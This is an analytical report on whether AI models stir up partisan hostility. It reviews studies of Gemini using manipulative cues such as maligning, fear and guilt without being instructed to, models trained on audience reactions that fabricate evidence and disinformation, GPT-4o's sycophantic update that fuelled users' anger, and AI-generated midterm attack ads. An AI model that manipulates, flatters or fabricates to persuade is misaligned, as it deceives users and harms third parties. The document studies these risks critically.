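
Othering and maligning, the "us" against "them" cue, includes scapegoating, which the researchers define as blaming a person or group without enough justification. In a conversation about private schools, "Those parents don't care what happens to anyone else's children" would count, but "the tax break costs the state a lot of money" would not.

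This cue is broader than an appeal to partisan spite. The maligned group can be landlords, bureaucrats or technology companies, and participants did not have to choose between parties on any of the nine policy questions. An appeal to spite also presents harm to a group as a reason to act, and a model can malign a group without doing that.

A second language model judged whether each reply contained a cue. It was right on 95 percent of the clear examples that outside experts had labelled. The researchers then collected harder cases, mostly replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and had two laypeople label each one. The judge agreed with them on only 57 percent. On a small sample of these harder cases, the experts hardly agreed with either the judge or the laypeople. Their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.05 with the laypeople, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement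 and 0 is no better than chance.

The disagreement is understandable because a judge has to decide whether blame is *unfair*, which often depends on facts outside the conversation. Whether "the middlemen are stealing the subsidy" is scapegoating depends on how much they are stealing. The researchers had selected difficult replies, so the 57 percent figure doesn't apply to all replies, but it does mean the rates below are approximate.

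### How often the model used them

In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of replies contained at least one manipulative cue when the model had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8 percent when it had only a goal. Appeals to fear, othering and maligning, and appeals to guilt were the most frequent cues in both conditions. Maligning therefore appeared in at most 8.8 percent of replies when the model had only a goal, and in fewer if some of the replies with cues contained only other kinds.

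A rate per reply can make a tactic seem rarer than it is for the person in the conversation. If cues fell at random, the chance of meeting at least one in five replies would be

1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ ≈ 0.37

without the instruction to manipulate, and about 0.84 with it. The real figures are probably lower, because a model that has appealed to fear once is likely to do it again in the same conversation, which concentrates the cues in fewer conversations. Even so, a substantial minority of people probably met a manipulative cue from a model that nobody had told to manipulate them.

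In simulated conversations, where another language model played the participant, the rates were much higher, at 64.5 percent with the instruction and 22.3 percent without it. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. The researchers could also prompt the model more aggressively when no human would read the replies. Either way, a developer who measured manipulation only with simulated users could get a rate more than twice as high as the one real people would encounter.

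Some of the simulations provide a check on the judge, because in them the model had no side to argue for and only helped the simulated person reach a decision. The judge found cues in just 1.9 percent of those replies, so mistaking ordinary advice for manipulation can't explain most of the 8.8 percent. The judge might still make more mistakes when a model is arguing hard for one side.

### More manipulation, about as many changed minds

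Participants who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards counted as having changed sides if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who began neutral or in agreement counted as having strengthened their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to full agreement, so someone who began at 60 had to reach 80.

| Result on public policy | Told to manipulate | Given only a goal | Cards |
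|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Strengthened their view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Talking to the model was clearly more persuasive than reading the cards, except on donations, where the difference could be due to chance. Instructing the model to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with a manipulative cue but made no detectable difference to any of the four results.

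People also barely noticed the manipulation. On a five-point scale, participants rated the two versions of the model almost equally helpful (4.24 with the instruction and 4.25 without), enjoyable (4.09 and 4.08) and knowledgeable (4.36 and 4.32). They rated the manipulative version slightly less balanced, at 3.50 compared with 3.70.

This is the study's best evidence on whether manipulative tactics persuade people, because the researchers assigned the instruction at random. It suggests that the full set of tactics adds little to ordinary argument about policy, though some tactics could have worked while others backfired. The estimate for changing sides is also imprecise, because each group had only about 500 people. The true effect of the instruction could plausibly range from 3 points fewer people changing sides to nearly 10 points more.

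Maligning could still have an effect. Suppose the instruction led the model to malign opponents in another 40 percent of conversations, and maligning made a person 10 percentage points more likely to change sides. The overall rate would rise by only 4 points (0.4 × 10), which is close to the 3 points in the table and too small for this experiment to distinguish from chance.

The instruction did make a difference on other subjects. In the health experiments, 55 percent of participants switched to the supplement the model was promoting when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 41 percent when it had only a goal and 46 percent with the cards. In the finance experiments, 49 percent strengthened their preference for an investment when the model had the instruction, compared with 42 percent without it.

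It is hard to say whether manipulation was responsible. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, because those were the ones they had tested the judge on. In the health experiments, participants also found the model less knowledgeable (2.78 compared with 3.32) and more repetitive when it had not been instructed to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model stiff on medical topics. The instruction may have helped partly by making the model better at conversation.

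### Maligning and belief change

Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model had maligned a group or cast doubt on the person's sources of information, and less likely where it had appealed to fear or guilt. None of the cues they studied was significantly associated with signing a petition or donating.

One possible explanation is that people's reactions depend on who is being criticised. A chatbot that appeals to guilt is accusing the listener, and people who feel accused tend to defend themselves. When it maligns an opponent or warns that the media can't be trusted, it is accusing someone else, so the listener loses nothing by agreeing and may feel that she and the chatbot are on the same side. This would also fit the earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that models which rebutted people changed fewer minds. It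 fits appeals to fear less well, since a chatbot can frighten people without criticising them.

The correlation may be very small. Each measure of belief change covered roughly 1,000 to 1,300 conversations with the model, enough for a correlation of about 0.06 to be statistically significant. A correlation that small would explain less than half of one percent of the variation in who changed their mind.

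Some of the correlations may also be flukes. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, although the researchers left out the rarest cues. Even if no cue were related to any outcome, chance alone would lead one or two of the 32 to pass the usual test for significance. The researchers corrected for the number of tests when comparing the conditions, but not when testing these correlations.

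### How a receptive listener could produce the same result

The larger problem is that the maligning was not randomly assigned. The model maligned opponents partly in response to what the person had said, and people who are easy to persuade may also be more likely to say things that prompt it.

Suppose 200 people who oppose ending the tax break for private schools each talk to a chatbot that argues for ending it, and that maligning opponents changes no one's mind. Half of the people start by grumbling about rich parents, and the other half ask about the cost. The grumblers were already close to changing their minds, and 60 percent of them do, compared with 30 percent of the others. The chatbot responds to what each person brings up, so it maligns private-school families in 60 of the 100 conversations with grumblers but in only 20 of the other 100.

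| | Conversations | Changed their minds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot maligned private-school families | 80 | 42 | 53% |
| Chatbot did not | 120 | 48 | 40% |

The maligning appears to win over another 13 percent of people, and its correlation with changed minds is 0.12, which would easily be statistically significant in a study the size of DeepMind's. But within each group of 100 people, those who heard the maligning were no more likely to change their minds than those who didn't.

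The same process could work in reverse for appeals to guilt and fear. If a chatbot uses them after its other arguments have failed, they will appear mostly in conversations with stubborn people, so they will seem to backfire even if they don't.

Differences between countries could also be misleading. American participants strengthened their views most often, followed by British and then Indian participants. If American topics also gave the model more opportunities to malign people or attack the media, as an argument about public broadcasters easily might, pooling the three countries would produce a correlation between those cues and belief change even if the cues had no effect in any country.

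Maligning may still have persuaded people. The judge's mistakes could hide part of a real effect, since random errors in detecting a cue usually weaken its correlation with anything else. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign whether the AI maligns opponents.

### What this means for partisan spite

If spite mobilizes people more than it converts them, conversations in which the model maligned opponents should have produced more signatures, and perhaps little change in belief. Instead, maligning correlated with belief change but not with signing petitions or donating. This is only mild evidence against the idea, because about 15 percent of participants who talked to the model donated anything, which leaves little variation to explain, and signing a petition about high-speed rail is not an obvious way to hurt the other party.

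We also can't tell from the experiments whether ill will was involved when maligning accompanied a change of mind. After the conversations, the researchers asked participants about their knowledge of AI and their trust in it, but not about their feelings toward any political party or group. A person might change her mind because she dislikes the group under attack, or because she takes the attack as information about who benefits from a policy. In the model with a weight β on other people's welfare, only the first explanation requires a negative β.

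King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's summary of the research, that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. She adds that DeepMind is exploring how to study deeply held personal beliefs ethically, because people might be more susceptible to influence on those subjects. Party loyalty is presumably one of these beliefs, or close to one. Most people care more about which party governs than about high-speed rail, so maligning could have a larger effect in a conversation about an election. The effect could also be smaller, since partisans have already heard most insults about the other side.

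### Models in the role of partisans

Gemini maligned groups without being told to, but it was still arguing for a side. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) tested how models react to loaded political messages when they have no one to persuade, and how much their reaction changes when a researcher gives them a political identity.

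One study tested six small open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), including versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers told each model that it was a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user, and asked how likely it was to endorse a message, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). The messages were 7,730 tweets from the start of the war between Russia and Ukraine and 3,532 passages from news articles. Human annotators had identified a slogan, name-calling, loaded language or an appeal to fear or prejudice in half of the messages in each set. The other half contained no persuasion technique. Name-calling is the closest of these four techniques to maligning.

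The average scores for the tweets were as follows.

| Role given to the model | Tweets without a technique | Tweets with a technique |
|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Left-leaning user | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Right-leaning user | 3.4 | 3.4 |

With no political role, the models tended to reject the loaded tweets. Both partisan roles made them more favourable to these tweets, but the right-leaning role had a much larger effect. The gap between the two partisan roles was only 0.08 points on ordinary tweets but about one point on loaded ones. The pattern was similar but weaker for news passages, with a gap of 0.24 points on ordinary passages and 0.52 on loaded ones.

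Antelmi and colleagues did not test the same message with and without an insult, so their results do not show that these models consider right-wing users fonder of name-calling. The loaded tweets may also have differed from the others in what they argued for. If more of them took positions that the models associate with the right, a model in the right-leaning role would score them higher whatever their tone. Endorsement also varied with the topic and the technique. A high score also does not show that a model would write such a tweet or that the tweet would persuade anyone.

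The result still matters when people give a model a partisan role, as someone running fake political accounts might. A single sentence of instruction removed much of these models' usual reluctance to endorse loaded messages. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, so they are far weaker than the leading systems but cheap to run in large numbers.

Testing hostile messages on simulated partisans is cheaper than recruiting real ones, and it exposes nobody to the messages. But a model playing a partisan may respond to an insult as a stereotypical partisan would. A company that used such models to choose between two drafts of a campaign message could pick the more hostile one because the simulated voters responded better to it, without learning whether real voters would.

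## Does training a model to win votes or attention make it more hostile?

In the main experiment on this question, researchers trained small language models to win elections with simulated voters, and the models began to use slightly more populist language. The researchers did not measure hostility to the other party. Companies have also trained models on real people's reactions, and one family of chatbots became more cheerful and less preachy over successive versions. Competition could make a model more or less hostile, depending on what its audience rewards.

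### How selection can favour hostility

The experiments with Gemini tested what a finished model writes when instructed to persuade. A developer can also change the model by training it on an audience's reactions. In the simplest version, the model writes two messages, an audience picks one, and the developer trains the model to write more like the winner. The developer can then repeat the process with the new model.

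Suppose a share p of the model's messages attack the other party, and an attack beats a civil message with probability q. If both messages are attacks, an attack is bound to win. The share of winning messages that are attacks is then

p² + 2p(1 − p)q

which differs from p by p(1 − p)(2q − 1). If 10 percent of messages are attacks and an attack beats a civil message 60 percent of the time, 11.8 percent of the winners are attacks. If the model copied the winners perfectly each time, attacks would make up about 43 percent of its messages after ten rounds. If attacks won only 40 percent of the time, they would fall to about 1 percent.

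This can happen even if the audience doesn't like hostility. Attacks may win because they are short or vivid, and the model will learn the hostility along with the style. But the share of attacks grows only if q is above one half and the model already writes some attacks. Arguments about whether competition makes models hostile are mostly about these two conditions.

### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this kind of training in simulated sales, elections and social media. They used two small open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

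In the election task, the model received a congressional candidate's biography and wrote a one-paragraph campaign statement. In the social media task, it received a news article and wrote a post meant to get as many likes as possible. In both tasks, the instructions required the model to stay faithful to its source.

The audience consisted of 20 personas played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which compared messages in character and chose one. Some of the personas are fictional characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Neither of these two descriptions mentions a political party, so these voters have no obvious out-party to resent.

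El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In "rejection fine-tuning", they trained a model on the messages the audience preferred and discarded the rest. In "text feedback", they also trained it to predict what the personas thought of the messages, so it learned from the audience's reasons as well as its choices. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then judged whether each message contained populist language or "disinformation", which El and Zou defined as any figure that was not in the source. This definition would include true figures missing from the biography and exclude lies that contain no figures.

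The table shows the share of messages that contained each.

| What the judge looked for | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| Populist language in elections | Llama | 23.0% | 24.4% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Disinformation in elections | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
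| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

El and Zou mostly describe these changes in relative terms, which can make small differences sound large. With rejection fine-tuning, the share of Qwen's messages with populist language rose from 26.69 to 30.01 percent, an increase of 3.3 percentage points, or about 12 percent in relative terms. The share with election disinformation rose from 5.70 to 6.97 percent, a larger relative increase (22 percent) but a smaller absolute one (1.3 points).

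The most alarming number in the study is a 188.6 percent increase in Qwen's disinformation on social media. The rate started at only 1.66 percent, so the increase amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's rate fell by 28.9 percent under the same training, but it still added unsupported figures more often than Qwen did.

The study's summary pairs a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with a 12.5 percent increase in populist rhetoric, but these figures come from different models. Llama, trained with text feedback, had the 4.9 percent gain, and its populist rhetoric rose by 8.5 percent. Qwen, trained with rejection fine-tuning, had the 12.5 percent increase in populist rhetoric but gained only 2.4 points in the simulated vote.

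Llama's social media runs are also evidence against a fixed trade-off between success and honesty. Its posts won more often and contained less disinformation after both kinds of training.

Populist language rose more consistently. El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas defined only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. Populist language rose by 14 to 25 percent in relative terms for both models under both training methods, while election disinformation did not change on average.

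However, the untrained Llama model used populist language in 23.0 percent of messages in the first set of runs and 20.9 percent in the second. The two rates should have been about the same, because the model had not yet been exposed to either audience. Something other than training apparently changed the rate by as much as training did in the first set. All eight comparisons within the sets still point in the same direction, which would be surprising if training had no effect.

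### Is populist language hostile?

El and Zou asked the judge whether a message used "charged populist language", with the examples "take back", "fight for the people" and "the system is broken". A candidate could use all three without mentioning an opponent. The judge would probably count a promise to fight for the people of Memphis but might not count a sneer at the other party's voters. The measure is closer to anger at elites than to partisan hostility, and it doesn't test whether a message offers harm to the other side as a reason to vote.

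One of the study's examples shows hostility. Before training, a candidate's statement called him a defender of the Constitution, and after training it described "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". That would fit the othering and maligning cue well, but El and Zou chose the example to illustrate the change and did not count how many statements attacked opponents like this.

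The personas may explain why the general kind of populism spread. El and Zou suggest that such language appeals to many kinds of people. An attack on one party should do worse with a mixed audience, because it offends that party's supporters.

The researchers checked their results with real people only in the sales task. Thirty-eight participants made 925 choices between product descriptions and preferred the trained model's version 56.2 percent of the time, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. This suggests that simulated shoppers can be a useful guide to real ones, but simulated voters may be less reliable. The participants also judged only which description appealed to them, so the check doesn't show that the misleading descriptions won.

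### Rewarding a model for changing minds

A developer can also reward a model for how far it moves someone's beliefs. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) did this with criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. One model played the prosecutor and had to use a fixed list of evidence. Another played a juror and, after each of three turns, reported how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward came almost entirely from the rise in that probability.

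The smallest model raised a stubborn juror's probability from 10 percent to about 59 percent before training and 96 percent after 100 training steps. It also invented more than six pieces of evidence per trial after training, up from about one. Across the models, the number of different manipulative or deceptive strategies per trial rose by more than 25 percent. The model fabricated more often with the stubborn juror than with a neutral one, which may be a bad sign for politics, where many of the people a campaign wants to convert are stubborn.

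Logical arguments, like fabrication, were associated with larger shifts in belief. The reward did not depend on whether the model persuaded the juror honestly or dishonestly, so training could favour whichever approach was easier to find.

The 11 bad strategies that Wei and colleagues counted included threats, rumours and false promises, but not hostility toward a group, such as othering or maligning it. One language model both played the juror and labelled the strategies. A human juror might have been more suspicious of a prosecutor whose evidence kept growing.

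### Likes, clicks and real people

Simulated audiences may also like different things than real audiences do. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit with answers that language models wrote for different levels of popularity. When the models aimed for more engagement, they added evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Real popular answers stood out more for emotion and memorable wording. A formula fitted to the models' answers was useless for predicting which real answers had done well.

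If models that play voters share this preference for logic, the simulated elections could understate how much training on human reactions would reward emotional attacks. But Zhang and colleagues tested what models write, which may differ from what they choose as judges. Emotional writing also isn't necessarily hostile, since it can be tender or funny.

Other researchers have trained models on records of what people liked. In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025) collected 2.7 million comments on Brazilian videos about climate change. They fine-tuned one copy of a Llama model on emotional comments from the most-liked tenth, and another on randomly chosen emotional comments. The first model's comments would get an estimated 7.25 likes each, compared with 2.20 for the second model's.

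Nobody posted these comments, so Dong and colleagues estimated each one's likes using the count from the most similar real comment. When they instead averaged over the two to five most similar comments, the advantage ranged from about twofold to threefold, so a few very popular comments could have a large influence on the estimate. The method is also somewhat circular, because it gives high scores to comments that resemble popular ones, and the first model had learned to write such comments.

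Comment length is another problem. The researchers' best prediction model correctly picked the more-liked of two random comments 88 percent of the time, but only 49 percent of the time, no better than chance, when the two were about equally long. A model trained on likes might learn little more than how long a popular comment usually is.

The Brazilian study did not measure hostility either. The closest it came was comparing models trained on comments that accepted or denied climate change. The model trained on acceptance scored highest, at 3.23 estimated likes, followed by the models trained on extreme denial (2.37) and ordinary denial (1.91).

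Meta has used real clicks to train a model that suggests wording to advertisers. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers took past ads that differed only in their text and taught a scoring model which versions people had clicked more. They then used its scores to train the model that suggests wording. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 American advertisers, those who had the new model got 6.7 percent more clicks per view than those whose model had only learned to imitate good examples.

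These were commercial advertisements, and the advertisers decided which suggestions to use. But the method requires only old messages and a record of how people responded to them, and many political fundraisers have both.

A developer can train a model on predicted reactions without showing anyone a post. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator built from the records of 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform. It predicts whether a particular user will like, share, dislike or comment on an item. Such a simulator would probably reflect how much its users actually like hostility more accurately than an invented persona would.

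### Why training might make a model more polite

People may not want hostility from a chatbot. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta repeatedly retrained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to make people chat more. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long tests with real users. Over 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 percent, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25 percent to under 18.

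Audience rewards probably contributed to this, but they weren't the only influence. Most of the reward came from paid annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies, and Meta also used safety training and corrected habits it disliked. One version was trained too hard to please the model that predicted user preferences. It scored extremely well on that model and used far more emojis, but real users who tried it chatted slightly less than before.

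A chatbot can also be pleasant to a user while encouraging her hostility toward other people. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also pleased them by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. If a partisan complains to such a chatbot about the other party, it may warmly agree that those people are as bad as she thinks.

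Training a model on one person's approval rewards politeness to that person but not fairness to people outside the conversation. The Twitter timelines that Milli and colleagues built from users' stated preferences had the same flaw, since the attacks they removed were mostly those on the user's own side.

Safety training also counters hostility by lowering p in the selection formula, the share of a model's outputs that are attacks before anyone rewards it. A low starting rate slows the growth of attacks but doesn't stop it, unless the rate is zero. Most assistants probably start out fairly polite, which would fit the finding in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026). Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, as Meta did with its advertising model, which helps preserve any politeness the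 original had.

Companies can also refuse to train a model for certain purposes. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini for the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe. Such checks don't stop anyone who uses an open-weight model. Wei and colleagues tried several remedies during training and got the best results by combining advice on honest persuasion, a few good examples and a penalty for bad strategies. A penalty works only on behaviour that the developer measures, so a penalty for fabrication might not discourage messages that are true but hateful.

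### Who does the choosing?

An average audience reaction can hide a few hostile messages that do extremely well. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a social network populated by AI agents. It found that 80 percent of the accounts that posted toxic content got slightly more engagement on their other posts, while the remaining 20 percent got far more on their toxic ones. Training a model on typical reactions might therefore push it away from toxicity, while training it to copy only the most popular posts might push it toward toxicity. These reactions came from AI agents, but a few viral insults could distort human data in the same way.

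The outcome also depends on the audience's political make-up. Suppose an attack on Republicans beats a civil message 70 percent of the time with Democrats and 20 percent of the time with Republicans. If 90 percent of the audience are Democrats, the attack's overall win rate, q, is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65, and training will make attacks more common. If the audience is evenly split, q is 0.45, and training will gradually remove them.

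People on opposite sides can approve of the same answer. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. Answers that gave one short paragraph to each side won similar approval from both. On average, their approval was less than 10 percent lower than that of answers that argued only for the rater's side. That loss is small for a company that wants customers from both parties, but a developer who trained a model only on one side's ratings might gradually push it toward one-sided answers.

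Democrats and Republicans may already be choosing different AI models. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, cite an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. To test the effects of such sorting, they trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback based on real surveys, one with an audience that was 90 percent Democratic and the other with an audience that was 90 percent Republican.

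The two copies gave different answers to between 12 and 41 percent of new survey questions on which the parties disagreed, depending on the model. The differences followed party lines on average. Törnberg and colleagues measured political positions, so the copies' positions may have diverged without either copy becoming ruder about the other party's supporters. In a smaller test with one model, drawing both copies' feedback from the whole population cut the share of questions they answered differently from 31.9 to 3.8 percent.

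## Is AI already being used to stir up partisan hostility?

American campaigns and their allies spent about $187 million in the 2026 midterms on ads containing AI-generated material, and many of these showed a real opponent in an invented scene. It is much less clear whether the ads made voters more hostile or changed any votes. On Reddit's largest political forum, comments became slightly more civil after ChatGPT appeared, although ChatGPT may not have been the cause.

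### Counting the advertisements

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, published its first count of AI ads in late May. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) put spending on them at $19.7 million or more. By early September, the count had grown from 33 ads to 164 and the spending to just under $80 million, according to the group's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reported 220 ads and $137 million by 11 October. The Wesleyan Media Project had found less than $50,000 in spending on AI ads in the whole 2024 campaign.

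The post-election total of $187 million comes from Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, which summarises an article by the journalism institute Poynter.

The New York Times reported in October that Republican campaigns or allied political action committees had produced more than 80 percent of the ads (quoted in Political Wire, *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms*, 2026). Democrats had paid for 12 percent, according to Greenwood, and the rest came from independents and issue groups. Deck puts the Republican share of ads after the election at 90 percent, but that figure probably refers to spending, which was already 88 percent Republican in October (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). For the share of ads to rise from 81 to 90 percent in about a month, the researchers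 would have had to find roughly 200 more ads, all of them Republican.

The known AI ads accounted for only 2 or 3 percent of all campaign ad spending. The tracking firm AdImpact put the total above $10 billion in late October, while the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put it above $7 billion.

The $187 million is also the estimated cost of showing every ad with any AI material in it, not the amount spent on AI. It includes ads in which AI produced only a handshake that would otherwise have come from stock footage. But the count leaves out many ads, because the Wesleyan researchers relied on news reports, AdImpact's records, disclaimers on the ads and their own staff's suspicions to find them. An outrageous fake of a famous politician is likely to make the news, while an ad with a chatbot-written script looks like any other, so the list probably overrepresents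 spectacular attacks relative to duller uses of AI.

Routine uses of AI may be more common. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants that Greenwood describes, 83 percent of political professionals said they used AI tools for work at least weekly, up from 59 percent a year earlier. Their uses include drafting scripts and fundraising emails. Most experiments on AI persuasion have tested text, and a count of video ads doesn't include that kind of AI use.

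Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, attributes the party gap to voters' attitudes. Republican voters are more favourable to AI, he told Rogelberg, while Democratic candidates risk their reputations by using a tool that they want regulated. James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, ran an ad titled "Made by humans, not AI". The gap therefore shows which party was more willing to use AI, but not which was more hostile, because a Democratic attack ad made with actors and a human editor wouldn't be on the list.

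### What the ads showed

Talarico was a frequent target. One ad from his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, shows a realistic fake Talarico at a desk, rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God is "nonbinary", then drawing himself with a crown in crayon on an open Bible. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, says the script quotes real remarks by Talarico but puts them in an absurd setting, whereas Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated. Talarico said of the ad's makers, "They are lying about a candidate in this race."

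The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee had already used a similar method. Reuters (2026) described a video in which a fake Talarico beams at the camera and recites social media posts that the real one had written years before. The AI-generated smile and tone of voice made him look delighted with the posts. A third ad, from the conservative group Citizens for Sanity, put him in a dress and had him sing about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things". It had millions of views, according to *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026).

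Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) cites several more examples from the New York Times. In one, a fake version of Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, laughs at cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". An Oklahoma group paid more than $200,000 to televise an ad that put Hillary Clinton cheek to cheek with the state's Democratic candidate for governor, captioned "Clinton Lover. Trump Hater." Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, posted at least 22 AI attack ads between April and mid-October. Nearly half of the ads on the Wesleyan list contained an AI version of a real politician.

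Democrats made AI videos too. *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a largely AI-generated video in which Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey fights Donald Trump in a boxing ring. Gottheimer was running in New Jersey's 2025 election for governor, so the video belongs to the campaign before the midterms.

Some AI ads attacked nobody. Mike Rogers, a Republican running for the Senate in Michigan, released a video of himself as a superhero who fights crime and rescues a cat, according to OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) said in June that campaigns used AI almost exclusively for attacks. That may be roughly right for the ads reporters noticed, but reporters are more likely to notice an ad that fakes an opponent than one that only fakes scenery.

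### When is an attack an appeal to spite?

An appeal to spite offers voters harm to the other side as the reason to vote. The harm has to fall on people or causes because of their side, and the ad has to present it as attractive in itself. An attack ad can be false and cruel but still offer an ordinary reason to vote, such as lower taxes. One way to check is to remove the harm from the message and see whether any reason to vote remains. Without the harm, "Elect Hale and watch their cities go broke" gives no reason to vote for Hale.

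Blakeman's ads fail this test. In one, the Democratic governor and the mayor of New York City sell a "political delusion pill", with side effects that include "chronic wallet shrinkage". The ad mocks both Democrats, but its case against them is that they cost the viewer money. The Genesis ad instead attacks Talarico's religious views as alien to Texans. It ridicules him and probably fits the othering and maligning cue, but it doesn't promise that anyone will suffer.

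The Oklahoma ad is closer, because its only information about the candidate is whose side he is on. Someone who votes against him for that reason shows negative partisanship. She may be acting out of spite, or she may have inferred from the caption how he would vote on taxes and abortion.

Paxton also used AI against Senator John Cornyn in the Republican primary, in an ad that showed Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat (Texas Tribune, 2026). The ad presents friendliness toward the other party as an offence. Participants in Gershon and Fridman's experiments showed a similar attitude when they hurt their own side to avoid helping the other, because helping felt disloyal. Such an ad can work on voters who wish Democrats no harm, but it makes cooperation between the parties riskier for politicians.

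Gottheimer's boxing match comes closest to offering harm as entertainment, since part of the fun for a Democratic viewer is seeing Trump get hit. But Trump is an officeholder rather than an ordinary Republican, and the narrator presents the fight as a metaphor for what Gottheimer does for his voters.

None of these ads promises policies that would hurt the other party's supporters, unlike the candidate in Webster, Glynn and Motta's experiment. The Wesleyan counts classify ads by sponsor, cost and labelling, so we can't tell from them how many other ads might make such promises.

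An ad can also provoke spite without appealing to it. The El-Sayed ad portrayed a leading Democrat as laughing at the murder of Americans. In the nastiness game, partisans expected far more ill will from opponents than opponents showed, and some of their own nastiness may have been retaliation for the ill will they expected. A fake video of an opponent enjoying atrocities could increase that expectation. If the 2026 ads produced spite, this seems the most likely way, but testing it would require an experiment that randomly assigned viewers to see the ad and then gave them the chance to take money from a Democrat.

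### Which ads needed a label

No federal law required campaigns to disclose AI in their ads. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a guide from the law firm Wiley, counted more than 30 states with laws on AI in political advertising as of June 2026. Most of these laws require a label. California requires the sentence "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Minnesota bans unauthorized deepfakes of candidates, even if they are labelled, when the maker intends to injure the candidate or influence the election.

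These laws have large gaps. Many apply only in the last 60 to 120 days before an election, so they would not cover a video released in March for a November vote. In October 2024, a court blocked another California law, which banned knowingly distributing deceptive AI election content. In 2025, a bill requiring disclosure passed the Texas House but stalled in the Senate.

Only 27 percent of the 220 ads carried a disclaimer. In the September count, labelled ads made up 31 percent of ads but only 22 percent of the spending. Viewers may also see a disclaimer late or miss it altogether. The notice on Paxton's Genesis ad appeared after 20 seconds, and Reuters described the one on the Senate committee's video as easy to miss.

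Political consultants want fewer labels on ads that use AI. Their association argues that a disclaimer can make an honest ad look untrustworthy, and it is lobbying for a federal rule that would override state laws and cover only "deceptive" AI content. Democrats wanted to make disclosure mandatory if they won back Congress, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026).

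Labelling addresses deception rather than hostility. A viewer who knows that El-Sayed never held those cards may still be more convinced that he is the sort of person who would. An ad filmed with human actors that truthfully promised to ruin the other party's towns would need no label anywhere.

### Did they change votes?

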